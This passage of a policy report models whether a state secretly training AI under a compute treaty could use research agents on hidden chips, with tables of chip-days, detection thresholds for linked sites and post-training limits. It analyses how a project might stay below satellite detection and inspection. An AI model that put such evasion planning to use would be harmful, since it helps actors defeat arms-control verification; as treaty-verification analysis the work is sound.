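| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Large tests | 5 | 45 | 450 |

With 1,000 chips and the low experiment share, 4,000 agents would have to share one large test, which would take most of the year and leave no capacity for smaller trials. Moving more chips to experiments would allow five large tests, but that is still very few for choosing among methods that behave differently at scale. The agents could run thousands of smaller trials instead, but they might miss methods whose benefits appear only in large runs.

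Some methods save less in small runs, so a project might also do better with a final run larger than C/E.

### When research only reduces the number of linked chips

A state with 100,000 hidden chips has more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it may not be able to link enough of them without being noticed. The direct run needs about 32,000 linked chips to finish in 90 days. A threefold gain lowers that to 11,000, a sixfold gain to 5,400 and a 36-fold gain to 900. The last two are below the roughly 10,000 chips at which satellite images become useful for finding a site.

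A year of research on all 100,000 chips would bring the project's total to about 37 million chip-days, roughly 13 times the direct run. The state might accept that if its scattered chips had no better use, but it could also link fewer chips simply by training for longer:

| Linked chips | Direct run on those chips | One year of research, then a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 270 days | 455 days, with a gain of 3 |
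| 5,400 | 540 days | 455 days, with a gain of 6 |
| 900 | 8.9 years | 455 days, with a gain of 36 |

With a gain of 3, the state would finish sooner by starting the long run immediately. With a gain of 6, research saves less than three months. Research makes a large difference only if it yields a very large gain and the agents can confirm their methods without linking more chips than the final run needs. A state that can wait a year and a half gets most of the benefit with methods it already has.

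A long run requires the linked site to stay hidden for all 540 days, while the research route uses it for only 90 days, plus any time needed for large experiments. If inspectors are much more likely to find one large site than many small ones, the longer exposure could matter more than the three months.

### Passing the frontier instead of matching it

Research is most useful to a state that wants a model better than any existing one. Epoch AI points out that copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' output mainly helps a project catch up. Both also make it easier to train a model directly, without doing the research first.

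The direct way to overtake the frontier is to make a larger run with known methods. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has delayed until January 2027, will take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If a treaty stopped that run and a state tried to make it in secret, it would need 43 million chip-days:

| Hidden stock | Direct route | One year of research with a gain of 6, then the final run |
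|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 119 years | 21 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 12 years | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 434 days | 437 days |

For this larger goal, the crossover rises to about 99,000 chips. With 10,000 chips, the direct route is too slow to be of much use, and even a gain of 6 from research would save nine years. The same 10,000 chips could match the 2026 frontier directly in under ten months, but going much beyond it would depend on research.

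With 100,000 chips, a state could use both routes in turn. It could train a 10^26 FLOP model in the first month, then spend the rest of the year on research with that model as a better seed. It would already have the model that others have, so it would not matter whether the research saved compute on that first run. Each further month of research would take up chips that the state could use for something else, such as a larger run.

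### Further training of an existing model

In the final step, a project could start from existing weights, perhaps those of its seed model, and improve them through reinforcement learning or other training.

Training after pretraining can raise capability considerably, as past models show. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. The companies measured prediction on different data and tested the models under different settings, so small differences mean little. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

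These figures don't include how much compute the further training took. If it takes a tenth of a full run, or 10^25 FLOP, the direct route needs 289,000 chip-days, which is 289 days on 1,000 chips, 29 on 10,000 and less than three on 100,000. Research with a gain of 6 would save compute only if it took less than 241,000 chip-days. A year of research would therefore save compute only on fewer than about 660 chips, compared with 6,600 for a full run.

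Further training therefore strengthens the direct route even with only a thousand hidden chips. They are too few to pretrain a frontier model in a useful time, but they could substantially improve an existing one. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in about three days, so the limit restrains only chips that inspectors can see.

The same starting point also makes research easier, because agents can test a new reinforcement learning method on existing weights without spending compute on repeating the pretraining. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model attempts problems, and this does not need one large cluster. For a state with a strong seed model, further training and research might hardly be separate, with agents improving the model a little at a time and then using the improved version.

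This variant is weaker if reinforcement learning can't make up for knowledge or abilities that the existing model didn't get from pretraining. The project would then eventually have to do a larger pretraining run. The Sonnet models show that there was room to improve models this way in 2024 and 2025, but developers have since put much more effort into this stage, so a project starting from a 2026 model may have less left to gain.

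### If agents deliver only part of the gain

In the public tests, agents achieved from none to about four fifths of the improvement that people had made. Those tests measured scores and training steps rather than the gain E, but applying the same shares to E can illustrate what happens if agents do worse than expected. Because efficiency gains multiply, half of a 36-fold gain is 6-fold, not 18-fold.

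| Share of the hoped-for gain | If the hope was 6 | Research must take less than | If the hope was 36 | Research must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 2.4 million chip-days | 36 | 2.8 million chip-days |
| 82% (Fable 5 in the speedrun) | 4.3 | 2.2 million | 19 | 2.7 million |
| 35% (GPT-5.6 Sol, generous reading) | 1.9 | 1.3 million | 3.5 | 2.1 million |
| 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal training time) | 1.3 | 0.7 million | 1.7 | 1.2 million |

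Even if research yields much less than expected, the longest it can take and still save time overall falls by less than a factor of four. With 1,000 chips and a gain of only 1.3, a year of research would still cut the total from 7.9 years to 7.1. With 10,000 chips and the same gain, research would have to take less than ten weeks to save time.

Some measured gains may also overstate how much more capable a model becomes. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on capability tests has not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree on why. A project that judged its methods by text prediction, the quickest thing to measure, could expect a gain of 6 and get a less capable model than it had planned.

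### How much research a sixfold gain takes

The result depends most on the assumed number of chip-days of research needed to find a given gain. A sixfold gain saves 2.4 million chip-days on a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the available evidence suggests that finding one could take far fewer or far more chip-days than that.

Barnett's catalogue gives the low estimate of research compute, between 57,000 and 570,000 chip-days for 36 advances that together cut the compute needed for pretraining by much more than a factor of six. If agents could find new advances with as little compute, research would save compute overall with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hidden chips, as long as the project stopped doing research once it had the gain.

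OpenAI's 2024 budget gives the high figure, about 94 million chip-days excluding final training runs. If that compute produced one year of progress at the sixfold rate, a sixfold gain takes 39 times more chip-days than it saves on a single run.

A smaller project would probably get more from each chip. The AI Futures Project's rule that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold allows for this. Applied to OpenAI's budget, it gives:

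| | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a sixfold gain | 75 years | 12.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Research compute used | 27 million chip-days | 46 million | 76 million |
| Increase in research productivity needed to break even | 11-fold | 19-fold | 32-fold |

By this estimate, a year of research would produce a gain of about 1.02 on 1,000 chips, about 1.15 on 10,000 and about 2.4 on 100,000, all below the 6 or 36 in the main comparison.

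The estimate is probably too pessimistic, since not all of OpenAI's spending went to searching for better methods. But OpenAI could use what other companies published, and a secret project under a research ban would have fewer new ideas to borrow. The slowdown rule is a guess about automated research rather than a measurement of OpenAI.

AI agents might provide the missing productivity. Even if OpenAI had employed all roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, a proportional share for a project with 0.4 percent of its compute would have been only about 20 people. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 1, an 11-fold increase in productivity takes about 121 times as much labour, or 2,400 agents. At five agents per chip, they would occupy about half of the 1,000 chips, so the project would come close to breaking even if each agent were as good as a human expert.

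At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of research, and research would not save compute on any of the three chip stocks. The agents tested in 2026 were also weaker than human experts. The closest available measurement of the productivity increase is METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic.

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. It is even less certain how much research a secret project would need for a given gain, because no one has published how much efficiency a developer gains from each additional chip-day of research.
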